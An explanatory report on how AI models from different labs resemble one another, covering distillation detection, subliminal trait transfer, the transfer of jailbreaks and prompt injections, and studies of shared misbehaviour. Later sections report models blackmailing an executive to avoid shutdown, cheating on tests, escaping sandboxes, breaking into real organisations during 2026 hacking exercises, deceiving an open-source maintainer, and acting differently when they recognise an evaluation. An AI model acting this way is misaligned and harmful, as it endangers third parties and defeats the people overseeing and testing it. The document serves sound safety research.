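A model that names the wrong maker is the simplest clue to distillation. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found this confusion in seven of 27 models. They attributed it to hallucination, because the confused models' outputs differed from those of the models they claimed to be. This difference is good evidence that the confused models aren't relabelled copies, but a model trained on a modest number of a rival model's answers could also differ from that rival overall.

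A model that names the wrong company as its maker is also weak evidence of distillation. When the Chinese company iFlytek's Spark appeared to say that OpenAI had made it, iFlytek blamed widely used training data that mentioned OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models which misstate their origin mostly name Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They may have been trained on those companies' models, but people also write about those companies constantly. A lab can also train a model to give the right name without removing anything else it learned from a rival.

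A stronger method looks for a change between two versions of a model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect text from each possible teacher and calculate

score = earlier version's loss − later version's loss,

where loss measures how badly a model predicts the text. A high score means that the later version has become better at predicting that teacher's writing. The comparison is necessary because some text is easy for any model to predict.

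Rawat and colleagues trained 24 student models from three known teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. Their method for identifying a model's teacher was right for all 19. In a further test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of seven public models known to have learned from it, but it failed on all seven when given only R1's final answers, without its written reasoning. Closed labs usually hide their models' reasoning, so those models are hard to identify as teachers.

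Detecting whether distillation happened at all is also harder than picking the teacher from a list of candidates. In one test, Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list and set the detection threshold without using any of that teacher's students. The method then wrongly identified another model as the teacher in five of 19 cases.

The results are tentative for models whose history is disputed. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, from March 2025, showed signs of having learned from R1 after its own November 2024 preview. R1 showed signs of having learned from OpenAI's o1 or from the QwQ preview. One sign was frequent use of unusual characters, as in o1, but the effect in R1 was about 13 times as large as in models deliberately distilled from o1. Something else probably contributed, since the comparison used a much older DeepSeek model as the earlier version. One of the researchers works at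 OpenAI, which helped fund the work and has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

A lab can make copying easier to detect by marking its model's outputs in advance. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into the word choices of two teacher models and trained a separately pretrained Llama model on each teacher's text. A watermark detector flagged about 80% of the students' texts, compared with about 1.4% for students of unmarked teachers. Statistical patterns can therefore pass between models from different labs through ordinary text.

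### Subliminal learning

Distillation can sometimes transmit a trait that is not visible in the text at all. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love something, such as pandas.
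2. Have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. Train a student on 10,000 of these lists, starting from the same model as the teacher.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, students often adopted the teacher's preference. The effect was largest for preferences about politicians. The ordinary student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. The teachers' number lists showed almost no trace of these preferences. For example, a simple classifier could barely tell the panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones.

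The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. But Cloud and colleagues also transmitted a tendency towards misaligned behaviour, so the risk extends beyond animal preferences.

#### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, using a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A student that started from the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A student that started from Meta's Llama did so in only a few per cent, up from none before training. These figures come from single training runs, but smaller repeated runs showed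 the same gap.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for why a student model picks up a teacher's preference more readily when the two share the same parameters. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts with the same parameters can imitate those numbers by shifting in the same direction, so it also acquires the love of cats. A separately pretrained model connects cats and numbers differently, so imitating the numbers transfers little of the preference.

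Hidden inheritance is greatly limited between labs that pretrain their own models, because those models start from different parameters. This applies to Claude and a Moonshot model even if Moonshot trained its model on Claude's answers, as the US agencies allege. The risk is higher when one lab builds successive models on the same pretrained base, or when a company builds on another's open-weight model.

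The training method also matters. After training on about 26,000 number lists, a Qwen student named cats 87% of the time when Feng and colleagues trained only a very small add-on to the model, but 3% of the time when they trained all of its parameters. Training all the parameters did transmit preferences with much more data, up to a million lists in one case, so a large distillation campaign couldn't rely on that method to prevent transmission.

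A teacher model's preferences pass to students from other model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In related experiments, a teacher with a hidden preference answered everyday instructions, and filters removed any answer that seemed to reveal it. Students from other families still picked up the preference, but the filters had probably missed some clues. For a teacher that favoured Catholicism, Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. When they generated new data and used a stricter filter, students named Catholicism about half as often.

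Between separately pretrained models, the visible content of the teacher's text, including its wrong answers, is probably a bigger danger than hidden transfer. Researchers have not tested hidden transfer between closed frontier models, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves that to future work.

### How much of the likeness comes from copying?

Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer added only 2 to 7 percentage points to how often two models gave the same wrong answer. The difference could be this small because common causes make all models alike, or because labs copy one another so thoroughly that it hardly matters who built a model. We therefore can't use it to tell whether copying causes the likeness.

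Kim and colleagues found high rates of matching errors in models that mostly came out in 2024 or earlier, whereas US agencies date the large Chinese distillation campaigns from late 2024, so those campaigns can't have caused most of that likeness. Some developers were distilling from OpenAI's models before then, but on the available evidence direct distillation probably explains a minority of the average likeness between the leading American labs' models.

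Copying probably explains more of the likeness among open-weight models, whose developers disclose heavy use of the same few teacher and judge models. It is also the best explanation for some specific oddities, such as a recurring phrase that appears in one model soon after another. The share due to indirect copying, through chatbot text on the web and shared data suppliers, is unknown and could be large.

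### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could run a controlled experiment by building many small models and varying one cause at a time. They could take web text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and split it into two halves with no websites in common. They would pretrain several models on each half, then post-train some on one teacher's answers and some on another's. All the models would answer the same questions.

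Let r(text, teacher) be the average correlation between two models' errors, with 1 for something the pair shares and 0 for something it doesn't. Then

effect of shared text = r(1, 0) − r(0, 0),

effect of a shared teacher = r(0, 1) − r(0, 0).

If the correlation were 0.30 for pairs of models that share neither text nor a teacher, 0.40 for pairs that share only text, and 0.35 for pairs that share only a teacher, then shared text would add 0.10 and a shared teacher 0.05. The remaining 0.30 would come from hard questions, a common language and architecture, and whatever the two teachers have in common. The researchers could break down that remainder further by using a second architecture for some models and training others on human-written answers instead of a teacher's. Every group would answer the same questions, so the researchers wouldn't need to estimate difficulty from the models' own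 answers, a method that can hide likeness in a uniform group.

The researchers could also plant harmless invented facts in one teacher's answers, some once and others many times, and count how many its students pick up. That would directly measure how often a mistake has to recur before it spreads.

Small models might not behave like frontier models, but a lab could run a partial test at full scale by comparing a model's errors before and after training on a rival's outputs. If copying matters, the model's errors should shift more toward the rival's errors than toward those of an equally accurate model from a third lab.

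## Does an attack that breaks one model's safeguards break the others?

An attack that breaks one model often breaks others, but how often depends on which model it broke first. In a test on models from 2025, attacks that had beaten the best-defended model succeeded on the rest 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten a poorly defended model almost never worked on the best-defended one. Models also seem to become easier to break with the same attack after they train on the same teacher model's outputs, although no experiment has yet shown that sharing a teacher is the cause.

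An attack transfers if it works on a model other than the one its maker targeted. Most of the evidence concerns jailbreaks, which come from the user, and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

### How often attacks transfer

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to make jailbreaks, and some of these also worked on closed models. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the jailbreaks succeeded over 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1 and over 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) cite a lower success rate, around 24%, for an attack made on one open model and used on a similar set of closed models. These models are now obsolete, and success rates depend heavily on the grader.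 Weak judge models often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful.

In a public competition in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, mostly by prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that successful attacks often worked on other models too, especially those from the same developer, and warns of "correlated failures across different AI systems".

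Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later competition with 13 models. They reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. How well they transferred depended on the model they had originally broken:

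| Attacks that had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (original target) | 44–81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | above 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

These rates may be too high, because participants could take an attack that worked on one model and adapt it for another. The first row is also based on only 44 attacks. But *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry. Attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on another model 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1.

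Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the strongest models exploit basic weaknesses in how all models follow instructions. A simpler possibility is that each attack has a certain strength, each model has a certain resistance, and an attack works whenever its strength is greater. Any attack that breaks the most resistant model would then break all the others, even if their developers had copied nothing from one another. Attack strength would have the same effect here as question difficulty has on an exam.

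Attacks can also transfer poorly between models. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get 14 models to make unauthorized payments. In the middle levels of the test, 83 of 2,809 attacks worked on at least one model. Of these, 43 worked on exactly one model, 28 on two, and none on more than five. Switching models would therefore probably stop a known attack, but it would give no general protection against new ones.

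### Why images transfer less well than text

The clearest evidence that attacks can fail to transfer comes from image jailbreaks. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open models that accept both images and text. Its image jailbreaks always broke the model they targeted but had little or no effect on other models, even ones built on the same language model. An image made to break eight models at once broke all eight but no others.

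In the experiments, attacks transferred only between nearly identical models, and only partially. In one case, where the models started from the same parameters and shared some training data, the attack raised the score for harmful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the other models, compared with about 87.5% on its target.

Gupta and colleagues explain the difference with two imaginary networks that give the same output for every input but arrange their internal numbers differently. Changing the input affects both networks equally. Changing the internal numbers directly does not, because the same numbers have different meanings in each network. If one arrangement is a random rotation of the other, and each network uses H numbers to represent an input, then

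typical effect on the second network / effect on the first ≈ √(2 / (πH)).

For H = 4,096, this is about 1.2%, and the effect is equally likely to be in the right or wrong direction.

Researchers have argued that an image acts on these models much like a direct change to their internal representations, whereas text is a form of input that all the models share. In their experiments, text attacks worked up to 100% of the time on some models they weren't designed for, but never on others. Image attacks transferred only when the models' internal representations were closely aligned. If representations converge as models improve, as the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts, image attacks may transfer more often.

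### Similar models, and models with the same data

Text attacks also transfer more reliably between similar models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 10,329 adversarial inputs on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Using only harmless prompts, it measured the models' similarity by comparing nearest neighbours, much as Huh and colleagues did. The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

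The researchers then made models more alike through distillation. In three experiments, they trained a student model from one family on harmless answers from a teacher model in another. In one, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the student also became more likely to work on the teacher, even though the teacher hadn't changed. This is hard to explain by the student just becoming easier to break, because if almost every jailbreak worked on the student, success there would do little to predict which ones work on the teacher.

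The experiment compares each student with itself before distillation, not with a student of another teacher, so it can't show how much of the effect was specific to the teacher. It still gives labs a reason to worry about distillation on the scale that Anthropic and US agencies allege, because a rival's copy could share weaknesses with the original even if it learned only from harmless answers.

Defences also transfer better between similar models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared 82 models from 24 providers. Borrowing a defence from the model that behaved most similarly worked slightly better than borrowing one from another model by the same provider. Models' answers to harmless questions helped predict how easily the models could be jailbroken.

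Sharing data has a much smaller effect than one might expect. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same safety training. The models came from 25 collections of pretraining data, with three separate pretraining runs on each collection and two rounds of post-training for each run. The researchers tested each model 20 times on 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared which prompts worked:

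| What two models share | Correlation between the prompts that break them | Chance that a reliable jailbreak on one is reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, in separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A second model pretrained on identical data differed in its weaknesses almost as much as one pretrained on different data. Repeating a run with the same random starting point and data order raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.844. Two labs that train on the same web pages may therefore share fewer jailbreaks than two companies that build on the same open-weight model.

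Even the models with different data had a correlation of 0.779. Some of that correlation arises because certain attacks are strong and certain requests are easy to refuse, whatever the model. When Chang and colleagues subtracted these effects on one set of prompts, the gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from separate runs grew from 0.21 to 0.53. The shared architecture and safety training may account for some of the remaining correlation.

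Differences between models matter less to an attacker who uses only the strongest prompts. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model were only about 8% less successful on a model trained on different data. These models had at most a billion parameters, so frontier models might behave differently.

### Counting the attacks needed to break a group

A transfer rate describes how one attack affects other models. It doesn't tell us how many attacks someone would need to break a whole group. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of this:

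systemic adversarial robustness = smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen share of the models / number of models.

Suppose one input breaks three of four models, another breaks the fourth, and no single input breaks all four. An attacker needs two inputs to break the whole group, so the score is 2/4. Breaking only three of the four takes one input, so the score at that level is 1/4. Low scores mean that a few attacks can break many models.

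The measure can distinguish between groups of models that look equally safe when each model is tested alone. Suppose each of four models is vulnerable to exactly one of the attacks researchers try. The score is 1/4 if the same attack breaks all four models and 4/4 if a different attack breaks each one.

Finding the smallest set of attacks that breaks every model is usually impractical, so the researchers look for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. The number of attacks they find is an upper limit on the true minimum, because a better search might find a smaller set. For a group of eight models, this number is only guaranteed to be within about three times the true minimum, even if every step of the search is perfect.

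The first test of the measure used 20 small programs of varied design that recognise handwritten digits. After all 20 had trained on labels from the same teacher model, it took fewer attacks to break 85% of them, although each program individually was about as easy to fool as before.

They then tested language models on 100 harmful requests. Each group trained first on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and then on outputs attributed to Claude Opus. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break every model in the group:

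| Group | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

A third group consisted of ten small models. After they were trained on R1's outputs, their systemic robustness at the 85% level fell by 15.0%, while their average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that learning from a common teacher creates shared weaknesses that can go undetected when each model is tested alone.

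### Is the shared teacher to blame?

The experiments don't establish that the shared teacher caused the loss of robustness, because they compare each group only before and after training on that teacher. They include no group whose members learned from separate teachers. If such a group lost just as much robustness, the extra training would be the cause, not the shared teacher.

Extra training can weaken safeguards. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training on harmless material can make models refuse less, even though their internal activity still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), models distilled from R1 identified risky content correctly 74.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the models they were built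 on. Additional safety training raised the distilled models' rate to 83.1%, which more than reversed the loss.

The scoring makes this problem worse because a model that complies with a plain harmful request counts as broken without any attack. Suppose eight models each need a different attack, and extra training makes three of them comply with the plain request. An attacker then needs five attacks instead of eight, although no two models share a weakness. This could easily happen with models distilled from R1. In the same study of harmless training, one such Llama model complied with 44% of plain harmful requests.

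The original models in the group of six had no safety training, so some of the change after distillation may reflect models learning to give usable answers, including harmful ones, rather than losing safeguards.

The gap between 15.0% and 5.3% is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each attack has an independent 25% chance of breaking each model, so that individual robustness is r = 0.75. After k attacks, an average share rᵏ of the models remains unbroken. Breaking 85% of the models therefore takes

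k = ln 0.15 / ln r,

which is about 6.6 attacks. If individual robustness falls by 5.3%, to 0.71, the number drops to about 5.5, a fall of 16%. A small loss of individual robustness can therefore produce the larger fall in systemic robustness even if the models' weaknesses remain completely independent.

Some evidence suggests that some shared weaknesses come from the teacher. General weakening can't easily explain why the digit-recognition programs became easier to break as a group when their individual robustness hardly changed. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that patterns in when an R1-distilled Llama model refused also appeared in a Qwen model distilled from R1. These results and the distillation experiments by Angell and colleagues make it likely that students of the same teacher acquire some of the same weaknesses, but the fall from 5.41 attacks to 4.07 is a poor estimate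 of how many they acquire this way.

A better test would train each of the eight models on a different teacher's answers to the same requests. If the average again fell to about 4.07, sharing a teacher would explain little of the change. If it stayed close to 5.41, sharing a teacher would explain most of it.

### Closed models with added filters

The attack counts in these experiments don't apply directly to Claude, GPT or Gemini. The researchers had full access to the open models' parameters, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Companies can also screen a closed model's requests and answers with separate filters, which may catch an attack that transfers to the model. Angell and colleagues recommend such filters because they don't depend on the model's own representations.

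This protection would be weaker if labs copied one another's filters or bought them from the same supplier, because an attack that got past one might get past the rest.

For now, the leading labs' defences differ greatly. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues) tested 1,500 jailbreaks on four closed models. A jailbreak counted as successful if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as biological weapons or hacking. Of the 500 jailbreaks designed with expert guidance, 385 succeeded on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 231 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 succeeded on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

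The success counts for Grok and Gemini, 385 and 231, add up to 616, so at least 116 of the 500 jailbreaks must have worked on both models. One attack can therefore break two of the four models, which gives a systemic robustness of 1/4 at the level of half the group. No combination of the attacks breaks all four, so the score at the level of the whole group is 1, the maximum. A different set of attacks might still break Claude and GPT, and Timm and colleagues warn that passing their test doesn't make a model secure.

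## Do models from different labs misbehave in the same ways?

Models from all the leading labs sometimes flatter users, cheat on tests or take harmful actions to finish a task. The rates vary widely, even among models from the same lab, so these behaviors are weak evidence of a monoculture. In 2026, models from four labs broke into real outside systems during security tests. The clearest link between those incidents was that the same contractor ran the tests.

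Two models can share a bad habit without having correlated failures. Suppose researchers run two models separately through many scenarios, and in any one scenario the first misbehaves with probability p and the second with probability q. Then

excess joint failure = average of (p × q) − (average of p) × (average of q),

where the averages run over the scenarios. The excess is above zero only if the scenarios that tempt one model tend to tempt the other as well. Most studies report only how often each model misbehaves overall, which can't show this.

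### Flattery and agreement with users' errors

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested for this by disputing the answers that three models from 2024 gave to mathematical and medical questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro changed its answer 62% of the time, and Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o each did so about 57% of the time. The rates are close, but in three-quarters of these cases the model corrected a wrong answer, which should hardly count as misbehavior.

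The gap was much wider on a harder test. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered theorems to make them false and asked ten models to prove them. GPT-5 accepted the false theorem 29% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time.

The best-known case of flattery involved only one lab. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to praise almost anything users told it. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Any lab that rewarded its model in the same way might get the same result, but rival chatbots didn't show a similar jump in flattery that month.

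### Cheating on tests

Some models pass a test by tampering with the scoring instead of doing the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks but in 0.7% of runs on a larger set of mostly software tasks. In the research tasks, o3 could see the code that scored it. The design of a test can therefore change a model's cheating rate about fortyfold, so rates from different tests are almost useless for comparing labs.

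*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models from several labs the same coding tasks. The tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. Models from Anthropic and Alibaba cheated too, mostly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

Whether a model cheats seems to depend more on how it was trained than on which company made it. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a strong chess program. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often tampered with the game unprompted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not reasoning models, did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

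The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a May 2026 METR report to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by making up results or covering their tracks. The count doesn't show whether such behaviour is equally common at each lab.

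### Blackmail under pressure

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, a model manages email at a fictional company. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon, and that the same executive is having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted how often each one threatened to reveal the affair:

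| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 12% |
| o3 (adapted scenario) | OpenAI | 9% |
| o4-mini (adapted scenario) | OpenAI | 1% |

Models from five companies blackmailed the executive in most runs, but blackmail rates among OpenAI's models ranged from 1% to 80%. Some of that gap may come from the scenario the researchers adapted for o3 and o4-mini, which had often misunderstood the original.

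At rates as high as those in the top rows, correlation hardly affects how often two models fail together. If Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 failed independently, both would resort to blackmail in 77% of paired runs. With those two rates, the figure would be between 76% and 80% whatever the correlation.

The researchers deliberately left the models no harmless way to reach their goals, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Newer models also do much better. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in this test. The scenario had been public for months by then, so part of the improvement may come from newer models having learned to recognise it.

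OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every tested model from both companies except OpenAI's o3. Models from both companies also sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operators.

Other failures differed by company. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. When OpenAI tested factual knowledge, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions they were unsure about, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and gave more wrong answers.

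### The break-ins of 2026

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. During such exercises in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each got into systems belonging to real outside organisations.

All four labs were using the same security-testing contractor, Irregular. Irregular acknowledged that it had "unintentionally" given models access to the internet, according to CyberScoop. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). An Irregular spokesperson confirmed that the Gemini incident involved the same security issues as those at other labs (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

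The exercises also shared a second flaw, in that the names of their fictional targets matched or nearly matched real ones. Google's fictional target had the same name as a real company. OpenAI (2026) describes the same kind of coincidence with a real web domain, and Anthropic found a nearly identical company name in the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, where four separate runs attacked the same real company. If several labs ran the same exercise, a single name could account for several of the break-ins.

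Meta said its model had acted "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The more detailed accounts show that the models behaved quite differently once they reached a real system:

| Model | How it treated the real system |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated it as part of the exercise, after trying to abandon the task |
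| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that it was real, assumed the exercise covered it and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Called it simulated despite strong evidence that it was real, and continued |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Called it a replica of the internet, then stopped on realising it was real |
| OpenAI model | Mistook it for part of the exercise |
| Google's Gemini | Mistook it for part of the test, then stopped on realising it was real |

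Labs' early explanations of why their models acted this way may be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence about whether the environment was real. Clearer evidence that it was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did until that evidence was unambiguous. Google's account, quoted in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Kitson, 2026), is that Gemini accessed websites "it thought were part of the test", and OpenAI's is similar. Both accounts resemble the one Anthropic withdrew, so they deserve some caution.

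The same reruns suggest that two models from one lab misbehaved for different reasons. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns, and evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate. A notice forbidding access cut it to about 23%, and a stronger instruction from the user cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had apparently misjudged what it was allowed to do, whereas Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its actions were real.

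Even when a model stopped, it may have done so by chance. When Anthropic reran its internal research model from the moment it had backed away, the model backed away again only about 5.5% of the time.

The contractor's mistake explains why these incidents happened at four labs within months of one another. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. But the mistake only gave the models an opportunity, and a more careful model could have declined to use it. The failures were correlated partly because the labs had bought the same service, which would have been true even if their models had nothing in common.

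### Seven models in one test

A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows a better comparison because several models attempted the same kind of task under similar conditions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

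| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had not seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way before. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved outside accounts and services but no comparable deception.

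The zeros in the last row are weak evidence that the other five models were safe, because those models averaged about nine runs each. A model as prone to misbehave as Mythos 5 would complete nine runs without an incident about one time in eight.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts and other material it had left behind. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. One lab's model therefore helped another's misbehave. This could happen even if neither had learned from the other in training, and testing each model alone would not reveal it.

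### How much models from one lab differ

Anthropic later built simulated versions of these situations and tested eight of its own models in them. In the hacking scenario, the only solution was outside the permitted area, and testers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system. In the ordinary coding scenario, they counted attempts to get out of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the model.

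| Model | Severe harm in hacking scenario | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These models all come from Anthropic, yet their rates of misbehavior range from 12% to 82% in one scenario and from 0% to 70% in the other. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst in both, but its own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often.

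Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5 also show that two models can both misbehave often without tending to do so in the same scenarios. Their average rates across the two scenarios are 48.5% and 70.5%, so if their failures were independent, both would misbehave 34.2% of the time. Multiplying their rates within each scenario and then averaging gives 31.7%, which is slightly lower because each model misbehaves more in the scenario where the other misbehaves less. Two scenarios are far too few to establish a pattern, but the same calculation over a hundred scenarios and several labs' models would measure correlated misbehaviour directly.

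Replays of the real incidents support the same conclusion. Anthropic placed several models at the points where the original models had chosen to go ahead, and recorded whether each one continued. Opus 5 declined every time at Mythos 5's decision point and about half the time at Opus 4.7's, but almost never at the internal research model's, where Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time. Each replay covered a single step and began with another model's actions, so it is an imperfect guide to what a model would do on its own.

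### Recognising tests

Models from several labs can often tell when someone is testing them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of test material and real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The ability now shows up in official safety tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

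A model that recognises a test can behave better or worse as a result. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was a test. In Anthropic's hacking simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after saying that the environment was simulated. Blackmail tests may therefore understate how dangerous models are, and hacking tests may overstate it. If models from several labs can recognise the same tests, the results could be misleading for all of them, even if the models have little else in common.

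### Why would models share these habits?

Shared training methods are the best-supported explanation for cheating, because reinforcement learning can reward a model for exploiting loopholes in the scoring. To test whether such training could lead to more serious behaviour, Anthropic simulated part of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on a hacking benchmark and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In a simplified version, none of Anthropic's eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit loopholes did so in 38% of runs.

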